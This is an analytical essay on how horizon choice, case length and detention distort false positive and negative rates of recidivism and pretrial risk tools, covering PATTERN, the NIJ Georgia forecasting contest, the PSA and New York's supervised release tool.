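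| Share of these not flagged (FNR) | 25.2% | 34.8% | 43.2% | 58.3% | 68.6% | 73.3% |
| Recidivism among flagged people (PPV) | 44.4% | 27.7% | 20.5% | 38.7% | 22.1% | 17.5% |
| Recidivism among unflagged people | 13.8% | 8.8% | 7.4% | 12.5% | 7.8% | 6.6% |

The men's cumulative FNR rises only from 25% to 30%, but PATTERN missed 43% of the men whose first new arrest or return to custody came in the third year. The cumulative figure changes slowly because 10,000 of the 16,436 men who had recidivated by three years did so in the first year.

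The scores still predicted risk in the third year, when flagged men were 2.8 times as likely as unflagged men to have a new arrest or return to custody, down slightly from 3.2 times in the first year. That is why the FPR keeps falling. The FNR rises because so many flagged men have already left by then that most of those who remain are unflagged.

### Error rates by race

The appendix also separates the counts by race and ethnicity, so the same calculation is possible for each group on the general scales.

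| | FPR, one year | FPR, two years | FPR, three years | FNR, one year | FNR, two years | FNR, three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 26.7% | 21.8% | 19.0% | 31.7% | 34.7% | 37.0% |
| Black men | 49.5% | 44.2% | 40.6% | 17.8% | 20.6% | 22.5% |
| Hispanic men | 29.7% | 25.6% | 23.4% | 32.7% | 36.0% | 39.2% |
| Native American men | 50.7% | 44.0% | 40.8% | 21.4% | 23.4% | 25.4% |
| Asian men | 19.3% | 14.3% | 11.9% | 37.8% | 36.0% | 37.3% |
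| White women | 14.9% | 13.0% | 11.2% | 60.5% | 62.7% | 64.0% |
| Black women | 15.8% | 13.8% | 13.1% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| Hispanic women | 11.2% | 9.7% | 8.9% | 62.5% | 67.0% | 69.2% |

The study included only 248 Native American women and 96 Asian women, too few for reliable rates at each horizon.

Half of the Black men who stayed clear for a year had been flagged, compared with about a quarter of the white men who did. The difference between their false positive rates narrows slightly, from 22.8 percentage points at one year to 21.6 at three. The ratio grows from 1.9 to 2.1, because the rate falls by 29% for white men but by only 18% for Black men. A longer horizon therefore makes the tool look slightly fairer by the difference but less fair by the ratio.

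Differences in base rates account for little of this gap. At one year, 29.2% of Black men and 27.2% of white men had recidivated, so if PPVs and FNRs were equal, Chouldechova's equation would give an FPR only 1.1 times as high for Black men. At three years the base rates were 50.0% and 43.2%, which would give a ratio of 1.3. The actual ratios are much higher because PATTERN flags 59% of Black men and 38% of white men. It therefore flags a larger share of the Black men who recidivate than of the white men who do, but its PPV is also lower for Black men (66% at three years, compared with 72% for white men).

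The difference in base rates is reversed among women, with 26.6% of Black women and 34.2% of white women recidivating within three years. Equal PPVs and FNRs would require Black women to have an FPR about 30% lower than that of white women. Their FPR was 1.9 percentage points higher, though this difference is within the margin of error. Flagged Black women were less likely to recidivate than flagged white women, with PPVs of 54% and 63% respectively.

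### Overprediction and underprediction

The institute's main test of racial neutrality compares people with the same score. Its consultants fitted a logistic regression that predicts three-year recidivism from the PATTERN score and the person's race or ethnicity. If a given score meant the same risk for every group, adding race or ethnicity would not improve the prediction. The institute prioritizes this test because it reflects the current emphasis in the field, and cites Skeem and Lowenkamp's *Risk, Race, and Recidivism* (2016) as an example.

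| Difference from white people with the same score, in percentage points | Men, general | Women, general | Men, violent | Women, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | −7.9 | +4.9 | +1.6 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | −4.4 | +1.3 | +0.9* |
| Native American | +12.5 | +11.1 | +1.4* | +2.2* |
| Asian | −9.3 | −9.9* | −2.1* | −3.3* |

*Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

A negative number means that PATTERN overpredicts the group's risk relative to white people. The general scales overpredict risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian people, though the result for Asian women narrowly misses statistical significance. They substantially underpredict risk for Native Americans. The overprediction for Black men and women was larger than in the previous year's report. The violent scales underpredict risk for Black men, who had more violent arrests than white men with the same score.

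The false positive rates (FPRs) barely reflect these differences. At three years, the FPR was 40.6% for Black men and 40.8% for Native American men, even though the general scale overstates risk for Black men and understates it for Native American men. Of the Native American men PATTERN rated minimum or low, 53% had a new arrest or return to custody within three years. The FPR for Native American men is high because PATTERN rates so many of them medium or high, including many of the few who have no new arrest or return to custody.

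Overprediction accounts for some of the FPR gap between Black and white men. If Black men at each risk level had recidivated at the same rate as white men, their three-year FPR would have been 36.8% instead of 40.6%, which would remove about four of the gap's 21.6 points. The rest comes from differences in the share of each group that receives each rating, which reflect PATTERN's inputs. For example, about a third of white men but 12% of Black men had the lowest number of criminal history points, and white men were older on average.

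Correcting PATTERN's general scale would narrow the racial gap in false positive rates by moving some Black men from the medium to the low risk category, whereas correcting the COMPAS scores in Broward County would have widened the gap there. A correction can therefore sometimes improve both calibration and the balance of error rates, so a conflict between the two is not always a reason to leave a tool unchanged.

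### Overprediction fades after the first year

The consultants repeated their regression for one and two years and found similar results, but they did not publish those figures. All three horizons are cumulative, so each includes the first year. The interval rates for men on the general scale look different:

| Rating | Year one, Black | Year one, white | Year two, Black | Year two, white | Year three, Black | Year three, white |
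|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 2.4% | 6.9% | 1.6% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Low | 13.8% | 17.2% | 10.6% | 10.9% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| Medium | 30.6% | 39.9% | 21.9% | 24.9% | 17.5% | 18.2% |
| High | 50.4% | 58.0% | 33.9% | 36.4% | 25.6% | 26.6% |

In the first year, Black men recidivated less often than white men at every risk rating, by as much as nine percentage points among those rated medium. By the third year, the two groups' rates were nearly identical, with differences within the margin of error. Almost all the overprediction in the three-year figures therefore comes from arrests and returns to custody soon after release.

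One possible reason is that general recidivism includes returns to federal custody, which the published counts do not separate from arrests. If white men returned to custody sooner than Black men with the same rating, the first-year rate would be higher for white men. Selection could also play a part. The white men with the highest risk at each rating may have left the comparison in the first year, leaving a group more like the remaining Black men. Changes in policing during the pandemic are a third possibility.

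The size of the bias depends on the decision. An official who uses the general scale on the day of release will overstate Black men's risk relative to white men's. But on these figures, there would be hardly any overstatement if the official used the same ratings to decide whether to end supervision after two years without recidivism. The overall FPR gap would remain, since interval and cumulative FPRs are equal.

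### New cutoffs and the search for a better outcome

The Justice Department has tried to reduce PATTERN's racial impact by moving the cutoffs between risk levels. In April 2022 the attorney general changed the cutoffs on the general scales, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *PATTERN 1.3 Score Sheets* date the new ones to May 7. The department estimated that 36% more Black men and 26% more Hispanic men might qualify as minimum or low risk, according to WABE's *Justice Department works to curb racial bias in deciding who's released*. The department did not change the violent scales, which it called an essential check for public safety.

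The error rates above already use the new cutoffs. A different cutoff can reduce the number of Black men who lose credits by mistake, but it cannot remove the overprediction, because the same score still corresponds to different risks in different groups. The unchanged violent scale also limits the benefit of the new cutoffs. It rates 56% of Black men and 35% of white men medium or high, and either rating is enough to lose the extra credit.

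The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wanted a more basic change, for PATTERN to predict new convictions instead of arrests. In a statement in the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice's Continued Review* (2022), it argued that arrests measure police practices more reliably than crime. The Department of Justice had earlier answered that it lacked conviction data and that other federal agencies also define recidivism by arrests. The ACLU replied that the department should at least know why people return to its own prisons, and could stop counting returns for technical violations and minor offenses. Analyzing the data without those returns would also help explain why the overprediction is concentrated in the first year.

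Work on a reconviction measure continues, but in January 2026 GAO reported that it was too soon to tell whether researchers could collect and use the data. Convictions come later than arrests. If police arrest a flagged man 30 months after release and a court convicts him 10 months later, he is a true positive at three years under the current definition and a false positive under a reconviction definition. If courts are slower for one group than for another, that delay would create a difference in error rates at a fixed horizon. An evaluator could avoid this by dating each conviction to the original arrest and waiting for the cases to finish, but would have to publish the results later.

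## A forecasting contest on Georgia parolees

PATTERN gives each person one score, which evaluators check at several horizons. In 2021 the National Institute of Justice ran a public contest, the Recidivism Forecasting Challenge, in which entrants instead made a separate forecast for each of the first three years after release. More than 70 teams took part, and some of the $723,000 in prize money was for racial fairness.

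The data covered 25,835 people whom Georgia released from prison to parole between January 2013 and December 2015. White, Applegarth and colleagues (2022), in *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, explain that the institute kept only people whom the state recorded as Black or white, because other groups were so small that entrants might have been able to identify individuals. Recidivism meant an arrest for a new felony or misdemeanor. Entrants could see the outcomes of the 18,028 people in the training data and had to forecast those of the 7,807 in the test data.

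### One forecast for each year

The contest used interval horizons. After the first round, the institute removed everyone arrested in year one from the test data, and entrants forecast year-two arrests for the people who remained. Before the third round, it also removed those arrested in year two.

| Test data | Year one | Year two | Year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men still in the data | 6,857 | 4,718 | 3,535 |
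| Of these, rearrested that year | 31.2% | 25.1% | 20.7% |
| Women still in the data | 950 | 742 | 611 |
| Of these, rearrested that year | 21.9% | 17.7% | 15.1% |

From the second round on, entrants also had information about each person's time on parole, such as drug tests, jobs and program attendance. Most teams built a new model for each round. A change in error rates between rounds can therefore come from the later horizon, the smaller group of people, the extra information or the new model.

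The institute measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if police arrest the person that year and 0 if they do not. If a model gives a man a 30% chance of arrest, the squared error is 0.49 if police arrest him and 0.09 if they do not. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives everyone a 50% chance scores 0.25.

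For the fairness prizes, any forecast of 50% or more counted as a flag. The institute then calculated:

Fairness score = (1 − Brier score) × (1 − |FPR for Black parolees − FPR for white parolees|)

An entry with a Brier score of 0.19 and a racial gap of two percentage points scores 0.81 × 0.98, or 0.794, and higher scores are better. The institute scored men and women separately. It chose the false positive rate because wrongly flagging someone as likely to reoffend can lead to excessive supervision. Research has linked excessive supervision to worse outcomes for parolees, and it takes officers' time away from others.

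### Did the racial gap grow for women?

White and colleagues report the average number of points that entries lost because of their racial gaps. The gap itself is slightly larger than this penalty. With a Brier score of 0.16, for example, a penalty of 0.0163 corresponds to a gap of about 1.9 percentage points.

| | Women, year one | Women, year two | Women, year three | Men, year one | Men, year two | Men, year three |
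|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries with a penalty | 47 of 57 | 44 of 55 | 28 of 54 | 50 of 57 | 49 of 55 | 41 of 54 |
| Average among these | 0.0163 | 0.0196 | 0.0251 | 0.0183 | 0.0159 | 0.0122 |
| Average among all entries | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.009 |

In the published result, shown in the second row, the average penalty rose for women and fell for men. The National Institute of Justice took this as a sign that the causes of racial bias in forecasting affect men and women differently.

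However, that row leaves out every entry without a penalty, and the number of such entries for women grew from 10 in the first year to 26 in the third. The last row counts them as zero, and there the women's average rises slightly in the second year and returns to its first-year level in the third. Most of the reported increase therefore comes from averaging over fewer entries.

The remaining penalties may have grown because the groups shrank. The test data had 261 Black women with no arrest in year one, but only 196 with no arrest through year three, so one extra wrong flag raised their FPR by 0.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 in the last.

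The decline among men remains under either method, but it is weak evidence that the forecasts became fairer. Arrests became rarer each year, so fewer forecasts probably reached 50%. When a model flags hardly anyone, the FPR is close to zero in both groups, so the gap between them is too.

### Black and white women change places

The order of two groups' rearrest rates changes in the training data. The counts below follow from the percentages White and colleagues published.

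| | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested in year one | 22.2% (165 of 743) | 19.8% (292 of 1,474) |
| Rearrested in year two, of those remaining | 17.5% (101 of 578) | 22.3% (263 of 1,182) |
| Rearrested in year three, of those remaining | 13.6% (65 of 477) | 13.6% (125 of 919) |
| Rearrested within two years | 35.8% (266 of 743) | 37.7% (555 of 1,474) |
| Rearrested within three years | 44.5% (331 of 743) | 46.1% (680 of 1,474) |

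Black women had a higher base rate than white women at one year but a lower one at two and three years. Among men, the Black and white rates differed by no more than 1.5 percentage points in any year.

Chance could easily explain which group had the higher rate at either date. The difference is 2.4 points at one year (margin of error 3.6) and 1.9 points within two years (margin 4.2). Chance is a much less likely explanation for the change between the years. In year two alone, white women's rate was 4.8 points higher (margin 3.9), and the test data show the same pattern (19.8% against 13.8%). In the combined data, the difference between the groups changed by 7.4 points from the first year to the second (margin 4.4). Among Georgia's female parolees, white women were therefore very probably arrested later than Black women, but it is less certain that the two base rates crossed.

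Even so, the difference in FPRs that an evaluator should expect from a tool depends on the horizon. By Chouldechova's equation, a tool with equal PPVs and FNRs would need an FPR for Black women that is about 16% higher at one year, about 8% lower at two years, and about 26% lower for the second year alone.

### How to win by flagging nobody

White and colleagues compared the entries with simple models that give each person the average rearrest rate for their sex, race and age group. The models' highest forecast was 43%, for Black men aged 18 to 22 in year one. No forecast reached the 50% needed to flag someone, so the models had no false positives but missed everyone police later arrested.

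Such a model satisfies equalized odds perfectly, because the FPR is 0% and the FNR is 100% in both groups, but it is useless for deciding who needs more supervision. These simple models were not accurate enough to win, but a team with a better model could get the same equality by lowering every forecast above 50% to just below 50%.

Capping forecasts just below 50% raises the Brier score very little. If a person's true chance of arrest is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². Lowering a correct forecast of 60% to just under 50% therefore adds about 0.01 to that person's expected squared error. If one person in ten has such a forecast, the Brier score rises by 0.001. By comparison, an FPR gap of one percentage point lowers the fairness score of an entry with a Brier score of 0.19 by about 0.008. Capping the forecasts is the better choice unless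 the team can keep the gap to about a tenth of a percentage point.

Mohler and Porter (2021), in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score*, tested this on the training data. They fitted models to 9,000 people and checked the one-year forecasts on the rest, with men and women together. Besides ordinary linear and logistic regression and boosted decision trees, they tried several methods meant to reduce the racial gap:

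- reweighting the data so that both racial groups counted equally
- fitting a separate model to each group
- penalizing differences in average forecasts between Black and white people who were not rearrested
- searching directly for the model with the best fairness score
- "shrinkage", which subtracts a constant from the forecasts of flagged Black parolees, but never takes them further than just below the cutoff

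All the models had almost the same Brier score, 0.192 or 0.193. None of the methods beat simply capping the forecasts. The same two researchers give error rates at three cutoffs in their contest report, Porter and Mohler (2022), in *NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Report for Team PASDA*. These are the results for linear regression:

| Cutoff | FPR, Black parolees | FPR, white parolees | Fairness score | Fairness score if capped |
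|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48.5% | 35.4% | 0.702 | 0.798 |
| 50% | 4.8% | 3.0% | 0.793 | 0.808 |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 0.808 | 0.808 |

The model is the same in every row. At a cutoff of 30%, close to the base rate, the racial gap is 13 percentage points. At the contest's cutoff of 50%, the gap is less than two points, and at 70% there is no gap because nobody has a forecast that high.

Porter and Mohler suggest that a cutoff near 30% would have made fairness matter more in the contest and perhaps led to more innovation. It would certainly have penalized teams more heavily for ignoring the gap. But capping would still have tied for first among the methods Porter and Mohler tried, scoring 0.798.

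At that cutoff, shrinkage cut the gap in false positive rates for linear regression from 13.1 points to 1.5. The reported fairness score of 0.795 implies that this raised the Brier score by only about 0.001, even for a model that still flagged more than a third of the people who were not rearrested. But the Brier score does not capture all the drawbacks of shrinkage. Shrinkage also removes flags from some Black parolees who will be rearrested, which raises the FNR for Black parolees, and it treats people with the same original forecast differently according to race.

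Porter and Mohler also say that they would not have capped their forecasts if the contest had instead penalized gaps in false negative rates. But a model that flags nobody has a false negative rate of 100% in both groups, so it would have avoided that penalty too. A contest that rewards equal error rates must also require the flag to be useful, such as by setting a minimum share of future arrests that it must predict.

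Capping worked in the real contest, where Porter and Mohler capped their forecasts for women in all three rounds and placed first, third and second for fairness. Their forecasts for men, which they left uncapped in the first two rounds, had racial gaps of 0.7 and 0.5 percentage points in those rounds and never placed in the top five. According to the National Institute of Justice's official results, a team called CrimeFree forecast more accurately than Porter and Mohler for women in year one, with a Brier score of 0.1538 against 0.1554. But CrimeFree did not place in the top five for fairness.

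### A winning model and the price of the cap

The team that came second for fairness among women in year one had capped its forecasts too. Its members, Circo and Wheeler, also won the small-team prizes for accuracy in year two for men and for the average of the two sexes (Circo and Wheeler 2022, *National Institute of Justice Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*).

Their year-two model was a set of boosted decision trees, in which each new tree is built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. They trained it on the 12,651 people in the training data who had no arrest in year one. The strongest predictors were the number of jobs per year, the share of days employed and the time between drug tests. Race was not among the top 20 predictors. A simpler logistic regression did nearly as well.

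With a cutoff of 50%, the model missed almost 84% of the people arrested in year two. Lowering the cutoff to 35% reduced the share missed to 66% but raised the false positive rate to 13%. Circo and Wheeler recommend choosing a cutoff based on the consequences of each type of error, or on the number of places an agency has for intensive supervision. In *Prelim results for NIJ Recidivism Challenge*, a blog post published soon after the contest, Wheeler (2021) wrote that the 50% threshold "does not make sense in practice".

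The team submitted the same capped forecasts for both kinds of prize, so the cap could prevent it from winning an accuracy prize. Wheeler, in *New paper*, later calculated that capping had raised the team's Brier scores in the first round by 0.001 to 0.002. Without the cap, the team would have come third or fourth among small teams. An increase that small would not matter to a parole office, but it was enough to lose a prize because the top four small teams' scores for men that year ranged only from 0.1916 to 0.1922.

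Chance had a similar effect on the rankings. Wheeler simulated how those four scores would vary with a different random split of the data, and the actual winner came first in only 43% of the simulations. *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports* (White, Rief and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that the differences between the winners had no practical importance, and that simple models did about as well as complex ones.

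Circo and Wheeler say they also tried building the fairness score into the model's training, but this did no better on new data than capping. They blame random variation in small groups. In their example, a model flags 10 Black and 10 white women, and police later arrest eight of the Black women and six of the white women. They call this a 20-point difference in false positive rates, but they divide the false positives by the number of women flagged rather than the number not arrested. In the year-two test data, 225 Black and 386 white women were not arrested, so two false positives among Black women and four among white women would give false positive rates of 0.9% and 1.0%.

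Their broader point still holds after the correction. Wrongly flagging one more Black woman would have raised that group's FPR by 0.4 percentage points and could have lowered an entry's fairness score by almost 0.004, while only 0.0013 separated first and second place for fairness among women that year.

As a remedy, they propose adding the gap to the Brier score with a weight of, for example, 0.1, instead of multiplying. This would reduce the influence of chance but would not stop teams from flagging nobody. In Mohler and Porter's test, the 1.8-point gap at the 50% cutoff would add 0.0018 to the score, while capping changed the Brier score by less than 0.001. They also suggest averaging the results over several cutoffs, which would do more to discourage capping, because capping forecasts below a low cutoff makes them much less accurate.

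### Information from the future

Forecasts for years two and three may look more accurate than they would be in real use. The supervision data were averages over the whole parole period, up to three years, so a forecast for year two could draw on events that had not yet happened. *Challenge Accepted?* (Jegede, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023), a critique by researchers at the ACLU and its New York affiliate, describes some winners' warnings about this. A team from the software company SAS believed that every top model owed its accuracy to leaked information and advised against using any of them.

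Porter and Mohler found that none of the 534 people in the training data with missing employment data had been rearrested. They therefore set the forecast to zero for the 274 people in the test data with the same gap in their records. A parole officer could not use this rule, because the pattern probably reflects how someone compiled the data afterward.

The accuracy scores fit this suspicion. For men in year one, the best Brier score was 9.5% lower than the best simple demographic model's. In year two, when entrants received the supervision data, it was 17% lower. Some of that improvement may be real, since a steady job could well predict staying out of trouble. In year three the advantage fell back to 9.5%, although entrants still had the same kind of data. White, Rief and colleagues acknowledge that leakage may have exaggerated the importance of some variables.

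The leak also affects the fairness results. If later records indicate that someone was not arrested, a model that uses them will not flag that person, and the count will omit a false positive that an agency would have made in practice. The FPRs in the last two rounds are therefore probably too low, and the racial gaps could be too large or too small.

Jegede and colleagues raise another problem, which affects all three rounds. The data included the risk score and supervision level that Georgia had given each parolee. Since closer supervision makes arrest more likely, a model could learn that high supervision predicts arrest, and an agency could use the model's forecasts to justify more supervision. They also argue that the 50% cutoff hid racial disparities, and that before designing the contest, the institute should have consulted people who had been on parole.

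### Testing the gaps for statistical significance

In a later study, *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, Joshi (2025) found much larger gaps in the same data. Joshi trained four kinds of model and tested whether the differences between Black and white parolees could be due to chance. Joshi treats "no rearrest" as the positive outcome, so the paper's false negative rate is what other recidivism researchers call the false positive rate. The table follows their usage.

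| Model | FPR, Black minus white | FNR, white minus Black |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4.2 points | −0.1 points |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 7.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Random forest | 8.8 points | 2.9 points |
| Gradient boosting | 5.4 points | 2.2 points |

All four models wrongly predicted rearrest more often for Black parolees. Three of them also missed a larger share of the white parolees who were rearrested. Calibration differed significantly by race in every model except gradient boosting, which was also the most accurate.

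Joshi divided the data into 250 parts, or folds, and made predictions for each part with a model trained on the other 249. The study then compared the racial groups' average error rates as if the folds were 250 independent samples. They are not, because any two of the models share almost all their training data. The reported test statistics for the FPR gaps, between 33 and 93 in size, are far too large for a data set of about 25,750 people. (The text of the study gives the number as 250,000, but its tables add up to the smaller figure.)

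A simpler calculation still supports the main conclusion. Joshi does not state a follow-up horizon, but the models predicted rearrest for most people, which suggests that the outcome was cumulative rearrest over three years. About 10,900 people in the data had no arrest within three years, so the standard error of the racial gap in FPRs is at most about one percentage point. The smallest FPR gap, 4.2 points, is more than four times that. Joshi also calls the FNR gap for logistic regression significant, but it could easily be due to chance.

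Joshi also switched each person's recorded race while keeping everything else the same. This changed the prediction for at most about 3% of either group in any model, so the models made little direct use of race. Most of the FPR gap must come from other differences between the groups, such as their criminal records, and from when and how often police arrest their members.

The choice of horizon helps explain why Joshi found gaps of four to nine points while contest entries had gaps of about two. The contest asked about one year at a time, and the share of people rearrested was 30% in the first year, 26% in the second and 19% in the third, all far below a 50% cutoff. Over the full three years, police rearrested 58% of the same people. If Joshi used the usual 50% cutoff, it would have fallen in the middle of the forecasts, where a model flags many people and produces many false positives, which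 leaves room for a larger gap between groups.

Capping would also have been a poor strategy in a contest about the cumulative three-year outcome. Lowering a correct forecast to just under 50% adds 0.01 to that person's expected squared error if the forecast was 60%, and 0.09 if it was 80%. Because 58% of people were rearrested, many forecasts would have been that high, and a team that flagged nobody would have lost far more accuracy.

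## Pretrial tools, whose follow-up ends with the case

Evaluators of prison and parole tools usually apply one follow-up horizon to everyone, but pretrial tools have no common horizon. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), for example, covers missed court dates and new arrests only until the current case closes. If one defendant's case closes within a week and another's stays open for a year, an arrest four months after release counts as a new arrest for the second defendant but not the first.

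In the earlier notation, let *C* be the time from a person's release to the end of the case. The false positive rate for group *g* is then P(S ≥ c | T > C, g), with *C* in place of the fixed horizon *t*. Two groups can have different rates because their members behave differently, because the tool scores them differently, or because courts take longer to finish one group's cases.

Case lengths vary widely. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) reports that the median felony defendant in that New Mexico county spent 50 days in the community before the case closed. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) reports an average of 114 days, with a standard deviation of 109, in two other New Mexico judicial districts.

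### The same arrest rate and two case lengths

Suppose two groups, J and K, each have 1,000 released defendants, and a tool flags 400 in each. Every week, in both groups, police arrest 2% of the flagged defendants not yet arrested and 0.5% of the unflagged ones. Cases last 10 weeks in group J and 30 weeks in group K.

| | J, 10-week cases | K, 30-week cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rearrested | 73 | 182 |
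| Not flagged, rearrested | 29 | 84 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 327 | 218 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested | 571 | 516 |
| Base rate | 10.2% | 26.6% |
| FPR | 36.4% | 29.7% |
| FNR | 28.4% | 31.6% |
| PPV | 18.3% | 45.5% |

The tool seems to wrongly flag members of J more often and to overstate their risk, since a flag in K is more than twice as likely to be followed by an arrest. If the evaluator had stopped counting arrests at 10 weeks in both groups, all the rates would have been the same for J and K.

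Real case lengths are harder to deal with because they depend partly on what the defendant does. Severson and Ferguson compared defendants who were free for more than ten weeks with those who were free for two weeks or less. After adjusting for PSA score and other factors, those free for longer had 3.7 times the odds of a new arrest and 382 times the odds of a missed court date. Severson and Ferguson explain that more time gives more opportunity to miss court, but opportunity alone probably cannot account for a 382-fold difference in odds. A missed date can also prolong a case, so the outcome affects the length of follow-up.

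The odds of a new arrest were 2.4 times the baseline for defendants who were free for two to four weeks, but only 1.3 times the baseline for those free for six to eight weeks, so the odds did not rise steadily with time free. Case length therefore seems to reflect the kind of case as well as how much time the defendant had to be rearrested.

### What the PSA validations found

Severson and Ferguson studied 22,387 felony cases from July 2017 to June 2023. Severson and colleagues wanted to cover six more districts, but poor jail release records limited them to 10,872 of 53,268 cases, all from two districts. Both studies measured accuracy mainly by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

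| | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest (flag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernalillo, men | 0.663 | 0.629 | 0.568 |
| Bernalillo, women | 0.662 | 0.642 | 0.570 |
| Bernalillo, Hispanic | 0.661 | 0.621 | 0.556 |
| Bernalillo, white | 0.659 | 0.641 | 0.585 |
| Bernalillo, Native American | 0.662 | 0.665 | 0.626 |
| Bernalillo, Black | 0.665 | 0.633 | 0.530 |
| Two districts, men | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.588 |
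| Two districts, women | 0.730 | 0.663 | 0.557 |

The 2025 study has no results by race because race was missing for 65% of the defendants. Its methods restrict the sample to people released before trial, but a table of sample characteristics lists only 83% as released. If the rest were in jail throughout, they could not have had a new arrest in the community, and the study's arrest rates are too low for released defendants.

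Severson and Ferguson compared defendants with the same PSA score and found few significant racial differences in new arrests, although Native American defendants who scored 2 had fewer than white or Hispanic defendants with that score. They also take the tool's similar accuracy across racial groups as a sign that it is well calibrated. That is weaker evidence, because they measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which shows only how well a tool ranks people within each group.

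The violence flag is the tool's weak point. For Black defendants, the flag was associated with 1.37 times the odds of a new violent charge (99% confidence interval 0.76 to 2.37), compared with 2.90 times for white defendants. Severson and Ferguson conclude that the flag's accuracy does not differ significantly between racial groups, because the confidence intervals for the area under the curve overlap. But intervals can overlap even when a difference is significant. The gap between the two odds ratios is nearly three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it, even though the study makes many comparisons.

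Both studies adjusted for time at risk in their regressions but not in these accuracy figures. In Bernalillo County, the flag seemed to work about equally well for men and women until the researchers controlled for time in the community, time in jail and several other factors. The flag's odds ratio was then 1.86 times as large for women as for men. An evaluator who ignores time at risk could therefore miss a difference between groups, although the other controls may have contributed to this result.

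Research elsewhere has also been favorable to the PSA. In *Where's the bias*, DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) found no evidence of bias by sex in Kentucky. According to Advancing Pretrial, the website of the project that helps courts adopt the tool, researchers found no evidence that people of color in Fulton County receive higher scores than their outcomes justify. This finding concerns calibration, so false positive rates may still differ by race.

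### New York City's supervised release tool

Lum and Shah measured false positive rates for a tool that New York City used to decide who could join a supervised release program instead of waiting in jail. The tool predicted whether a defendant would be arrested for a new felony before the case ended, and a "high" rating made the defendant ineligible.

| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
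| Area under the ROC curve | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| FPR, counting "high" as a flag | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| FPR, counting "medium-high" and "high" | 11% | 22% | 17% |

Black defendants with no new felony arrest were about twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged, under every definition Lum and Shah used. Yet in every risk category except the lowest, white defendants had fewer felony rearrests than Black or Hispanic defendants. COMPAS showed the same two patterns in Broward County. Lum and Shah examined race but not sex. Their figures describe the tool before the city changed the cutoff for "high" in mid-2019.

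The tool's developers tried to adjust for case length by including the number of days at risk in the regression that produced the point values, so that a trait would not get extra points just because it was common among defendants with slow cases. But the false positive rates above are still based on following each person to the end of the case. The developers also dropped anyone whose case was unfinished in mid-2011 and who had no warrant, which removed some of the longest cases. Lum and Shah think survival analysis, which models the time until arrest, would have been easier to justify.

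### Defendants who stay in jail

The New York data cover 92,004 defendants, of whom 47,370 were released before trial. Nobody knows how many of the others would have been arrested again if released. Judges try to detain the people they consider most dangerous or most likely to disappear, so the detained defendants are not a random sample.

Detention can distort error rates. Suppose a tool flags 400 of 1,000 defendants and, if the court released everyone, police would arrest 100 of the flagged people and 60 of the others. The court instead detains some of the flagged people, chosen at random.

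| | Court releases everyone | Court detains a quarter of flagged people | Court detains half of flagged people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, not rearrested | 300 | 225 | 150 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested | 540 | 540 | 540 |
| Flagged, rearrested | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Not flagged, rearrested | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| FPR | 35.7% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| FNR | 37.5% | 44.4% | 54.5% |
| PPV | 25% | 25% | 25% |

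If the last two columns were two racial groups, the group that the court treated more harshly would have the lower measured FPR. The people most harmed by a false positive are those jailed because of it, and they are missing from the count. The PPV stays at 25% here only because the court chose at random whom to detain. If judges can tell which flagged people are the most dangerous and detain them, the PPV among those released falls too.

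This seems to have happened in New York. The tool would have rated 11% of all Black defendants and 5% of all white defendants as high risk, but the FPRs among released people were only 7% and 3%. If everyone had been released, and 15% of people rated high and 7% of all defendants had then been arrested for a new felony, the FPRs would have been about 10% and 5%. Judges made these release decisions in 2009, before the tool existed, but they could see many of the same facts about each defendant.

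Lum and Shah describe a failed attempt to correct for this. The developers added each defendant's estimated chance of release to the regression, a method called a Heckman correction. This correction is not valid for logistic regression, and the developers also applied it wrongly. The two probabilities they apparently meant to combine added up to as much as 2.

Another approach is to predict the missing outcomes. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, study this approach for loans and hiring, where a lender learns whether someone repays only after granting the loan. They prove that fairness among accepted people does not guarantee fairness overall. One common measure compares the share of qualified people accepted in each group, but that share is always 100% when only accepted people are counted.

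They also work out how prediction errors affect the estimated gap in base rates between two groups. The error in the gap is *r*₁*e*₁ − *r*₀*e*₀, where *r* is the share of each group rejected and *e* is the average prediction error for those people. A model that is equally wrong about both groups can therefore still create a disparity if their rejection rates differ. For example, if courts detain 40% of one group and 20% of another, and the model overstates every detained person's risk by 10 percentage points, the estimated gap is off by two percentage points.

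Alternatively, an evaluator can give more weight to released people who resemble detained ones, much as in the corrections for lost records. The weights become unstable when courts almost never release a certain kind of defendant. Both methods also work poorly when judges act on information missing from the data, such as a threat against a witness.

Economists can solve part of this problem by comparing judges. New York assigns bail judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct among 20%, 22% and 24% of those they release. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimated misconduct rate of 26% for all defendants.

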